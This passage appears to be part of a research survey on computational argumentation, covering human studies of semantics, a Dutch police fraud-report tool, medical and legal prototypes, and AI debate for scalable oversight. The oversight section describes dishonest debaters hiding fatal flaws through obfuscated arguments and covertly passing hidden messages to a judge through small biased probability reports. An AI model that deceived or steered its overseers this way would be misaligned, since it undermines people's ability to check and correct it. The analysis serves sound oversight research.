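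Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume added a graph with a cycle of three arguments in their first study, published in 2018. The best predictors were CF2 and some related semantics, which beat both grounded and preferred. CF2 works as follows:

1. Divide the graph into groups, so that within a group one can get from any argument to any other by following attacks. An argument that isn't part of a cycle forms a group of its own.
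2. Start with the groups that no outside argument attacks. From each, choose a conflict-free set that cannot grow any larger.
3. Remove the arguments in other groups that the chosen ones attack, and apply the same procedure to what remains.

Suppose three clerks each report that the contraindication belongs to another patient. But the first says that the second is unreliable, the second says the same of the third, and the third of the first. Each clerk's argument also attacks b, the contraindication, which attacks a, the case for X. Under the preferred semantics, no clerk's argument can be accepted, because each attacks the only argument that could defend it. The only extension is therefore empty, and the program reaches no conclusion about X. CF2 doesn't require defence within the cycle, so it can accept any one of the three clerks' arguments. That argument defeats b, so all three CF2 extensions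 contain a.

*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) describes a second study with 61 students and twelve graphs of three to eight arguments. The students imagined searching for treasure on an island where some islanders lie. Every attack was a statement that another islander was not trustworthy. The students saw the arguments as text and as a graph, and marked each one as accepted, rejected or undecided. They discussed their answers in small groups before giving a final individual answer. The table shows how often each semantics predicted those final answers.

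| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 with mostly coherent answers | 27 of the 49 who departed from grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |

An answer counted as coherent if it followed rules that all the tested semantics share, such as rejecting an argument after accepting its attacker. The difference between the CF2 and grounded semantics among all students was not statistically significant.

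The grounded semantics predicted the students' answers much better than in the first study, probably because the task was harder. This semantics left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" at any sign of doubt would agree with it most of the time. Cramer and Guillaume found that 22 of the coherent students always answered in line with it. CF2 was the best predictor for the other 27, but this comparison is somewhat biased against the grounded semantics, because the researchers selected these students for disagreeing with it.

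The students had also received some training. They were instructed to trust an islander unless they had a good reason not to, and they learned from worked examples to reject an argument if they accepted its attacker and to leave two arguments undecided if they attacked each other. So the study shows that most people can apply the basic rules when they have had a short lesson and can see the graph. A doctor who sees an argument graph for the first time on a busy ward might do worse.

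CF2 was clearly wrong on one graph, which has a cycle of six arguments. CF2 can accept two arguments on opposite sides of the cycle and leave out another even though that argument's only attacker is not accepted. Only a third of the 27 students gave answers that matched CF2 on this graph. In *SCF2*, Cramer and van der Torre (2019) propose a variant that avoids this by accepting any argument without an accepted attacker, unless the argument or one of its attackers is in a cycle of odd length. The variant seemed to match the students' answers better than CF2 and grounded semantics, but this difference was not significant either.

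### Should a system match human judgement or correct it?

Cramer and van der Torre want a semantics that matches what people consider rational. They take the experiments as a reason to doubt the principle of defence, on which Dung's theory rests. But people's judgements count against a principle only if people judge such cases well. The experiments couldn't test this, because the island had no actual treasure and so no answer was right or wrong. The researchers also set aside twelve students whose answers were often incoherent, so they already treated some human judgements as mistakes.

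Matching how people judge arguments would also create a problem in structured argumentation. Cramer and Guillaume note that CF2 violates closure under strict rules in ASPIC+, so a program using it might not accept everything that strictly follows from its conclusions. A hospital that relies on strict rules to prevent two drugs from being given together should be reluctant to give up closure.

Which semantics a system should use depends on its purpose. A system that chooses explanations needs to predict what the doctor will conclude, and CF2 is a reasonable candidate for that. A system that advises on treatment needs the semantics that most often leads to the right decision, which may not be the one people find natural. CF2 gives the right result if the three clerks all compared the patient numbers and merely dislike one another, but if their accusations are true and none of them checked,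 the grounded semantics correctly leaves the matter undecided.

A system could compute both results and alert the doctor when they differ. Here, the alert would point to the cycle of accusations, which the doctor could resolve by reading the patient number on the entry.

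## Where has argumentation been applied, and how far has it got?

Researchers have built argumentation systems for medicine, law, security, robotics and other fields surveyed by Vassiliades and colleagues. Most of the systems described in this report are prototypes, and good experimental results don't show that an organisation could use them every day. The clearest exception is a Dutch police tool that helps people report online fraud, which has been in use since September 2019. It uses a few dozen hand-written rules about one kind of crime and doesn't need a language model.

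### Law: arguing from past cases

In 1987 Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley described HYPO, a program that used past cases to argue about US trade secrets law. One side cites a precedent with the outcome it wants, the other side contests the comparison, and the first side rebuts. Prakken and Ratsma later used a similar exchange to justify the outputs of classifiers.

HYPO also suggested hypothetical variations of a case. Lawyers preparing for trial can't be certain of every fact, so it helps to know which facts would change the argument. They can then ask the client about those facts, or prepare a reply in case the other side raises them. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, notes that HYPO's hypotheticals attracted less attention than the rest of the system.

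Two later programs built on HYPO. CABARET was designed to reach legal decisions, while CATO taught law students to recognise the differences between precedents. More recent models, such as those of the philosopher John Horty, determine which outcome the precedents force, as Prakken and Ratsma's method does. Odekerken extends this to cases with missing facts. If every way of filling in the missing facts leads to the same outcome, nobody needs to investigate further.

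*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) compares four ways of explaining a legal decision. Examples are intuitive, but readers have to work out the underlying principle themselves. Rules state the principle but fail in cases that no rule covers. Hybrids of the two are hard to build. Arguments take more effort to model, but people can challenge and revise them. Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that arguments are the most robust choice and fit European law best.

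This conclusion rests on analysis and invented cases, not on a test with judges or lawyers. It also depends on their claim that nobody can challenge explanations by example or by rule. That claim is too strong, because HYPO's opposing side did little but challenge examples.

One of Prajescu and Confalonieri's own cases shows why a program should do the calculation. A publisher accuses a blogger named Bob of unlawfully quoting a book. The graph has nine arguments, and they declare the publisher the winner because its five arguments form the largest set. But the number of arguments in a set doesn't decide whether it is preferred, and the publisher's set isn't admissible. Nothing attacks Bob's argument that he named the book and its author, and that argument attacks the publisher's main claim, so the claim fails under all four of Dung's semantics. Bob's claim that he acted lawfully fails too,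 because he has no good answer to the argument that his article discouraged sales. A solver would have shown the publisher's lawyer which argument still needed a reply.

### Public administration: reporting online fraud

When the Dutch police launched their tool, they were receiving 42,000 reports of online trade fraud a year, about 10,000 of which turned out not to involve a crime, according to Security Management's *hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*. During one heatwave, dozens of people reported a web shop that had sold air conditioners and never delivered them. Its Chinese supplier had let it down, so the customers needed legal advice, not the police. Other reports lacked important facts, so analysts had to contact people to get them.

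The tool starts from the person's account of what happened. Simple text-matching patterns pick out facts, such as that the person paid, and the person can correct any mistakes. An ASPIC+ program then builds arguments from these facts and evaluates them under the grounded semantics. Experts from the police and the Public Prosecution Service helped develop the program's 43 rules, starting from the article of the Dutch Criminal Code that defines fraud. The possible conclusions are seven follow-up actions, including accepting the report, rejecting it or passing it to a human expert.

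The tool asks questions until all seven conclusions are stable. A conclusion is stable if no fact the person could still add would change it. A question is relevant if its answer could help make a conclusion stable, and each time the tool asks the relevant question that comes first in an order the experts fixed in advance.

Suppose the only rule were that a case is fraud if the customer paid, nothing arrived and the seller used deception. Either a fake tracking code or false contact details would count as deception.

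| Known so far | Could another fact change the conclusion? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| nothing arrived | yes | ask whether the customer paid |
| nothing arrived, customer didn't pay | no | stop, because the rule can't apply |
| nothing arrived, customer paid | yes | ask whether the tracking code was fake |
| the same, and the code was fake | no | stop, because the rule applies |
| the same, but the code was real | yes | ask about the contact details |

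A customer with a fake tracking code doesn't have to answer the question about contact details. The real rules have exceptions. The police have since extended the rules to attempted fraud, where the customer noticed in time and didn't pay.

The tool can ask about 15 facts, each of which may be true, false or unknown. Excluding contradictory combinations, there are 5,443,200 possible states of knowledge. Checking stability exactly is hard in general, so the tool uses a faster method that takes 1.7 milliseconds on average. This method sometimes fails to detect that a conclusion is stable, in which case the tool asks the person an unnecessary question. It never treats an unstable conclusion as stable, so the tool doesn't give an answer prematurely.

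Writing the main rule was fairly easy, but the experts struggled with counterarguments. The police normally want people to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date before reporting a fraud. The experts found it hard to decide whether reporting sooner should also count against a report of attempted fraud. Odekerken and colleagues asked them for verdicts on sample cases and revised the rules to fit. They had earlier tried machine learning, but it ignored missing information and gave advice that they couldn't explain well. They also lacked good training data, because busy analysts often hadn't asked all the relevant questions.

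By the time of Odekerken's thesis, people had used the tool more than 300,000 times and rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average. Its advice agreed with the analysts' decisions on about 85% of submitted reports, and the analysts typically decided independently of it. The 85% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because if 10,000 of 42,000 reports don't involve a crime, a tool that accepted every report would be right about 76% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the tool has more than two possible answers and some people probably drop their report after reading its advice. Some disagreements arose because analysts had newer information, for instance about a web shop the police had since investigated.

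The tool is still in use, according to its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, last changed in November 2025. Users can correct the facts but can't change the rules. They can also ignore the advice and file a report, which the police process regardless of the tool's advice. At the launch, users could also switch back to the ordinary form at any step, Medemblik Actueel reported.

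The police lab has also built a tool for judging suspicious web shops. No legal rule defines a dishonest shop, so the tool uses Horty's approach to precedents to compare each shop with ones that analysts have already judged. Rules first establish the features to compare. For instance, if a program finds a trustmark logo on a site and the trustmark company has no record of the shop, the logo is presumably fake. An analyst who sees that the picture isn't a trustmark logo can correct this, and the tool recalculates its advice. A chapter by Odekerken in *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool as still in development, but a year later the thesis described it as implemented at the police. Odekerken's chapter also lists two proofs of concept, one to help officers choose among more than 600 types of crime and one to produce a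 to-do list for the situation they are in.

### Medicine: exam questions and competing guidelines

Hong, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *ArgMed-Agents*, get the arguments from a language model instead of from experts. The model plays several roles:

1. As generator, it proposes a treatment by filling in an argument scheme: given these facts about the patient and this goal, the treatment promotes the goal.
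2. As verifier, it asks critical questions, such as whether the treatment has side effects and whether there are alternatives. If an answer is unsatisfactory, the generator writes a new argument that attacks the old one.
3. As reasoner, it passes the finished graph to a solver, which looks for a treatment that stands.

One exam question concerns an 18-year-old woman with recurrent headaches and a tremor. The system proposes valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil as preventive drugs, then rejects valproic acid because of its side effects and because it could worsen the tremor. It accepts either of the other two. Propranolol is also a standard treatment for this kind of tremor, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the graph contains only attacks, so this advantage could count only as an attack on verapamil, and the system didn't produce one.

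Hong and colleagues tested the method on 300 questions from MedQA, a dataset of medical licensing exam questions, and 300 from PubMedQA, a dataset of research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe.

| Model and method | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct question | 52.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 48.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-3.5, ArgMed-Agents | 62.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4, direct question | 67.8% | 72.9% |
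| GPT-4, chain of thought | 71.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4, ArgMed-Agents | 83.3% | 81.6% |

With GPT-4, the gain over chain of thought on MedQA is about 12 points, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance, though the gain of about four points on PubMedQA could be. These results are better than those of most general-purpose argumentation methods, but both models are old, and the critical questions give the model several more chances to detect a mistake. The table doesn't show whether the solver contributed anything beyond those extra chances.

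Hong and colleagues also conjecture that the system's reasoning contains an error exactly when no treatment stands. This is useful as a warning, since a doctor should be suspicious if the arguments defeat every option. But it also implies that the reasoning is free of error whenever a treatment stands, which can't be right, because the generator may leave out a contraindication. The verifier may miss the omission too, because it is the same language model with different instructions.

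Competing guidelines are a harder problem than exam questions. Hong and colleagues mention clinical conflicts among the earlier uses of argumentation. Guidelines mostly deal with one disease at a time, so for a patient who has had both a heart attack and a stomach ulcer, one may recommend aspirin while another warns against it. A program can turn the two recommendations into arguments that attack each other, but they tie, as in the Nixon diamond. Somebody has to break the tie by weighing the risk to the heart against the risk of bleeding for that patient. ArgEval mostly avoids the problem because it covers a single disease.

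### Public debate, recommendations and forecasts

Few citizens read parliamentary transcripts, so a language model's summary may be all they see of a debate. Cunningham and colleagues use argument graphs to check whether such summaries are fair. A language model builds one graph from the transcript and another from the summary. In each graph, the speakers' arguments attack or support the provisions under debate. Provisions start with a strength of 0.5 and arguments with a strength of 0.2. A program then compares the provisions' final strengths, calculated with DF-QuAD, between the two graphs.

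They tried this on summaries of two European Parliament debates by two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku.

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of wording and meaning (BERTScore) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Provisions with the same balance of support and opposition | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Provisions whose strength changed by at most 0.1 | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

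The usual similarity score is nearly the same for all the summaries, but the argument graphs suggest that all of them misrepresent the debates. One provision was a request for the European Commission and member states to continue a programme for better regulation. In the argument graphs, it scored 0.47 for the debate, 0.54 for Sonnet's summary and 0.89 for Haiku's, which kept only one argument against it.

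The omission is real, but the scores probably exaggerate it. Haiku's summary has three direct supporters and one attacker. If each stayed at 0.2, the provision would rise only to about 0.64. The rest of the increase must come from links among the arguments in the summary, which Cunningham and colleagues built under different rules from those in the transcript. An argument in the transcript can attack or support only earlier ones, but links in a summary can run in both directions, so arguments can strengthen each other. The model that built the graphs also classified only 68% of argument pairs correctly in a separate test, though the task isn't easy for people either, since human annotators agreed with each other on 76.6%.

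Dung-style acceptance was no help in judging the summaries, because no provision was accepted in any of the graphs and so every summary counted as perfect. Cunningham and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and leave user studies to future work. Even so, a reader who doubts a summary could use the two graphs to see which objections it left out.

Recommendations and forecasts are easier to check in some ways. When a film recommender argues against *Hulk*, Ana is the best judge of whether its reasons match her taste, and she loses only an evening if she watches a bad film. No one can judge a forecast such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030" with the same authority, and people can reasonably disagree about every base score. But researchers can eventually compare the forecast with what happened, so they can measure accuracy without asking anyone to judge the arguments.

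### Why most systems are still prototypes

| System | Source of the arguments | Who can challenge them | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYPO and CATO | past court cases | the opposing side in the argument | research and teaching |
| Police fraud tool | experts' rules and the user's facts | users correct facts, analysts decide for themselves | public use since 2019 |
| Police web shop tool | experts' rules and past decisions | analysts | implemented at the police by 2024 |
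| ArgMed-Agents | language model | the same model, as verifier | tested on exam questions |
| Debate summaries | language model reading the text | readers, in principle | tried on two debates |

The fraud tool's task was unusually well suited to argumentation. Bex (2023), who works on these systems with the Dutch police, notes that the legal rules were known and the domain was bounded. The police and prosecutors also had the authority to say what the rules meant and which question should come first. Since the tool uses the grounded semantics, nobody had to decide whether to score an argument 0.6 or 0.7.

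Its mistakes also do fairly little harm, because people can ignore the advice and an analyst reads the report anyway. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a very different Dutch system, which the tax authorities used to look for childcare benefit fraud. It was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities made families repay money because it had flagged them. An argument graph might have made that bias easier to see, but letting a tool decide whom to penalise is a much bigger step than taking its advice.

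One success is weak evidence that the same approach will work elsewhere. The police had their own AI laboratory, worked with Utrecht University and spent several years on the tool. With that investment, another method might have worked as well. According to the Algorithm Register, the tool works better than a simple decision tree because it can explain which legal rules led to a question. But the user rating and the agreement with analysts don't show whether a well-designed decision tree would have done worse.

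Few medical tasks are this convenient. A treatment decision can depend on far more than 15 facts, guidelines change, and doctors and patients may rank the same risks differently. Courts have the authority to rank values, but Prajescu and Confalonieri note that courts may rank them differently and that the rankings change over time. Language models can draft the arguments, but someone still has to check them. Vasileiou and colleagues say that current prototypes such as ArgLLMs and ArgRAG still operate in constrained settings.

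Somebody also has to maintain the rules after the researchers leave. For the police to-do list, Odekerken requires that officers can write and update the rules without an argumentation expert, and lists this as a remaining challenge. Meeting this requirement may take longer than improving the solver, since the fraud experts found it hard to place a single exception.

A hospital that wanted to copy the police's approach could start by checking whether a contraindication in a patient's file belongs to that patient. This is a much smaller question than which drug to prescribe, and it depends on a few facts, such as the patient number, the date of birth and who made the entry. The records office has the authority to settle it, and an unnecessary question from the program would take a doctor a few seconds to answer.

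## Can argument let a weaker judge check a stronger machine?

A records office can settle whose contraindication is in a file. But a machine might recommend drug X based on hundreds of studies and a long calculation about this patient, which nobody at the hospital could have produced or fully checked. More generally, people have to supervise systems that can do things they can't, a problem researchers call scalable oversight.

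One proposal is to have a second machine search the argument for flaws, so that a person only has to settle the small point on which the two machines end up disagreeing. In theory, this works if the person judges such points correctly and the argument still holds if a few of its parts are wrong. In experiments, however, debate often didn't help when the judge lacked expertise rather than information.

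### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to debate a question before a human judge. The agents take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because one agent's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

A board game shows why this could help. Suppose there are 30 options at each move, and an AI claims that White can force a win within ten moves, counting both players' moves. A judge working alone would have about 590 trillion (30¹⁰) possible games to check. In a debate, two agents play White and Black, and the judge checks only the game they play. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true.

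A judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE through debate, provided the debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Without a debate, the same judge can settle only questions in NP, for which an AI can provide evidence that is quick to check.

In a first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

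Debates about real work would narrow the disagreement step by step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They trace the function to a call to a software library, then disagree about which version is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

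Debate resembles the proof game for the grounded semantics, where an opponent challenges an argument and a proponent replies. But players in the proof game choose arguments from an existing graph, whereas debaters produce them as they go.

| | Formal argumentation | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the attacks? | whoever builds or edits the graph | an opponent that gains by finding a flaw |
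| Who decides what stands? | a program applying a fixed semantics | a person ruling on what the debaters dispute |
| What must people get right? | the arguments, relations and any scores | the small claims that reach the judge |

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate depends on the honest debater finding the flaw in the other side's argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments with human debaters and judges in which the honest debater often failed to do so. The dishonest debater could build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

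Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has found. A quick test can prove that the factors exist without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still claim that there is no prime factor below some number and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor RSA-2048. If the debate continues, the dishonest debater can keep splitting the range.

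A judge could probably see through this trick. The researchers were more worried about physics questions, where they could build such arguments for every question they studied. A debater does this by choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then arguing from it. After many repetitions, the debater usually has enough false but plausible subclaims to defend almost anything. Honest arguments could also be long, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to rule for the honest side.

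The researchers did find remedies for simpler tricks. For example, to stop debaters from changing what they meant, they proposed saving a copy of the AI debater at each statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. This is stricter than a commitment store, but it doesn't help an opponent who can't find the flaw.

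An argument graph has the same weakness. The grounded semantics accepts any argument that nobody attacks, whether no good attack exists or nobody has found one. Suppose a machine argues that X is safe because none of the 1,000 entries in the patient's file rules it out. The argument has one premise for each entry, and one premise is false. A doctor who checks ten premises at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one.

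The doctor can also attack the conclusion, for example by pointing out that the patient reacted badly to X last year. In ASPIC+, if the conclusion follows strictly from the premises, the reversed rules turn this evidence into an attack on every premise, because if X is unsafe and the other 999 premises are true, the remaining one must be false. If no argument ranks above another, the grounded semantics then accepts none of the premises, and it accepts neither the conclusion that X is safe nor the conclusion that X is unsafe. This blocks the machine's argument, but a mistaken report of a bad reaction would also block a sound one.

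### Winning without finding the flaw

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people could judge, and that argument may be far too long.

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, avoids this by changing the opponent's job. The prover divides a claim into subclaims. The estimator only states how probable each subclaim is and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim a person can judge. The prover scores points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

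Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true but concludes that the argument fails because one of them must be false. If the prover picks one at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 point nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. That averages to zero, so the prover doesn't benefit from hiding the flaw from both sides.

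But an estimator could also cast small doubts on every part of a sound argument. An honest prover is sure to come out ahead only if the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε. If two thirds of a drug's studies find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. If a conclusion needs all 1,000 of its premises, ρ is 1,000.

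The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof also allows the estimator computing power that grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per step. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. In July 2026 the researchers corrected the main theorem of their earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The first debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the second debater, Bob, shows that her claim is too sensitive to errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A person judges the last subclaim.

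Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and that a majority would be enough. If there is really no majority, at least 17 of her 66 papers must be wrong or not support the claim, so checking one of them at random exposes her about a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 papers support it, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time. Bob can therefore object that the claim is too sensitive.

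With a ρ of 4 and three rounds of division, each run catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64. About 190 runs, each needing one human judgement, would catch it 95% of the time. If each round split every claim into 99 subclaims, reading everything would take 970,299 judgements.

Under this protocol, each debater does best by being honest on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can work with substantially fewer human judgements if it treats people as a black box that only answers questions.

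I think this result matters a lot for medicine. These protocols handle questions like whether most studies support a drug well, but they are worst at questions like whether anything in this patient's file rules the drug out, because one entry can change the answer. Bob would reject even a truthful argument of that form, and the proof implies that there is no shortcut, so a person or a reliable program has to go through the file.

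### What happened with real judges

The theory takes the person's ruling on a small claim as correct by definition, so experiments have to show whether people can judge reliably. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate didn't improve judges' accuracy on questions about short stories, but Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that it did on questions from the same collection. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and a larger gap in knowledge, because their judges couldn't read the story. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that both human and model judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

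These experiments also led researchers to compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises results from 2023 and 2024, in which judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two debaters when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were people, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

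Judging an argument is harder for someone who has all the facts but lacks the expertise than for someone who hasn't read a story but can understand quotations from it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that in the harder case, debate could do worse than asking the judge directly. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 expert-level questions for which exactly one of two AI advisers had the right answer. The judges were two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

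In the debates, each adviser had to defend its first answer for five turns. Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative in which the advisers look for the crux, the specific premise or step on which they disagree, and either can switch to the other's answer. The judge then reads the exchange and decides.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
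| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better adviser's first answer, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Tossing a coin between the two advisers' answers would give 50%, so on average debate did not help these judges choose between them.

Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed little to that result. The advisers nearly always agreed in the end, and in one analysis the judge adopted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how well the advisers resolved their disagreements. With the first pair, someone who always trusted Claude Sonnet 4 would have been right more often. With somewhat stronger judges, debate was slightly more accurate than disagreement resolution.

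Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, but warn that honest advisers can still reach a false consensus, as they can in inquiry dialogues. If two advisers both read the misfiled contraindication, they would agree to withhold X, and the judge would follow their advice.

There is also a theoretical argument for having debaters cooperate. Debate is meant to train AI systems, but Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning argument may exist without the debaters being able to learn it. They construct problems that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes but opposed debaters can't learn at all. They also show that each error by the judge can lead to several by the learner. For any constant d, there are problems where the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge but at least on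 the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gets k debates wrong.

### Questioning a single machine

A doctor usually has only one machine to question. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover (the machine) tries to convince a weaker verifier (the person). The person chooses something to check, the machine supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once the passed checks provide enough evidence.

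Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least c. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q).

In their example, a machine claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one. A random check misses the problem 99% of the time, so q is 0.99. If the person gets 90% of checks right, the false schedule passes each check with a probability of up to 0.991. It takes 332 checks to bring the chance that it passes them all below 5%, but Zhang and colleagues assume that a person has time for about 20. Each of the 332 checks is also a chance for the person to reject a correct schedule by mistake.

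Other tasks have much better checks. To test whether a machine has multiplied two matrices correctly, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Under assumed figures for how tiring each task is, a person using five such checks would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% when redoing the multiplication by hand. But redoing the multiplication would also meet the 5% target if it were half as tiring as assumed.

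The guarantees hold even if the machine is dishonest and nobody can see inside it. But they require a known value of q, which arguments in ordinary language rarely have. If a doctor asks why X is suitable and gets a fluent reply, nobody can say how often the machine would have given an equally good reply for a false claim.

In simulations without human participants, Zhang and colleagues had one model defend an answer while another questioned it without prescribed checks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones. The weaker model was a useful check only on questions it could partly follow. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the harder exam, accepting 73% of correct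 answers and 37% of wrong ones.

Breaking an argument into small steps doesn't necessarily make people reliable judges either. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges spotted some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Steering a judge with true statements

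A debater can also influence a judge without lying. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which the debate isn't about. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also suspects the maintenance crew.

They prove that a debater can pass a hidden message in a version of doubly-efficient debate. The debater reports a probability at each step, and the rules have to tolerate small errors because both sides are estimating. A debater who shifts every report slightly in one direction stays within the tolerance and barely affects the verdict, but the hidden message becomes clearer with every round. If the shift is half as large, the debater needs about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount of information.

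As a partial remedy, the opponent can challenge the average error over many rounds. Over 100 rounds, this can detect a steady shift one-tenth the size of the smallest that a single-round check can detect. It catches only steady steering, and it takes more of the judge's time. The result is also purely formal, since it measures how much information the transcript carries, not whether a person would notice it or change their mind.

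In a hospital, the machine could truthfully show that X is unsafe for a patient while citing only entries made by one nurse.

### What an argument leaves hidden

All these methods check the machine's statements. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so there may be no written steps to compare with the argument a model produces afterwards.

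Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may need an argument that doesn't mirror their own reasoning, so a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty. For example, an experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance from having seen many cases, but have to justify the diagnosis to a layperson with textbook criteria.

A person who checks the argument can still establish that the conclusion is well supported. For a single decision, that may be all they need. If the matrix product is right, it doesn't matter how the machine found it. Likewise, if X is safe and effective for this patient, the patient should get it even if the machine recommended it because of the ward.

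The hidden reason matters for other patients because a machine that makes a sound case for X on one ward may make an equally convincing case for a second-best drug elsewhere. Each argument could pass inspection, so someone would have to compare many decisions to see the pattern.

### When the machine checks the person

A machine can use the same methods on a doctor's argument. It can compare each premise with the file, have a solver test whether the conclusion follows, and look for the step whose failure would do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Mercier and Sperber suggesting that people judge other people's arguments better than their own, a weakness that a machine's checks could make up for. They also cite evidence that criticism written by a model helps people find flaws they would have missed.

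But a doctor may give in to a machine only because it argues better. In a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, explanations from a language model helped people work faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. A machine could also hide an error unintentionally, by answering a correct objection with forty plausible premises, one of them false. The doctor would have minutes to find the false premise, which even another machine might miss.

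A hospital could limit this by requiring the machine to end each objection with something the doctor can check independently. If the objection is that the doctor has opened the wrong patient's file, the doctor can look at the wristband. If the objection rests only on the forty premises, the doctor's failure to refute them is weak evidence that it was wrong, and a second doctor should examine the patient before anyone dismisses it.
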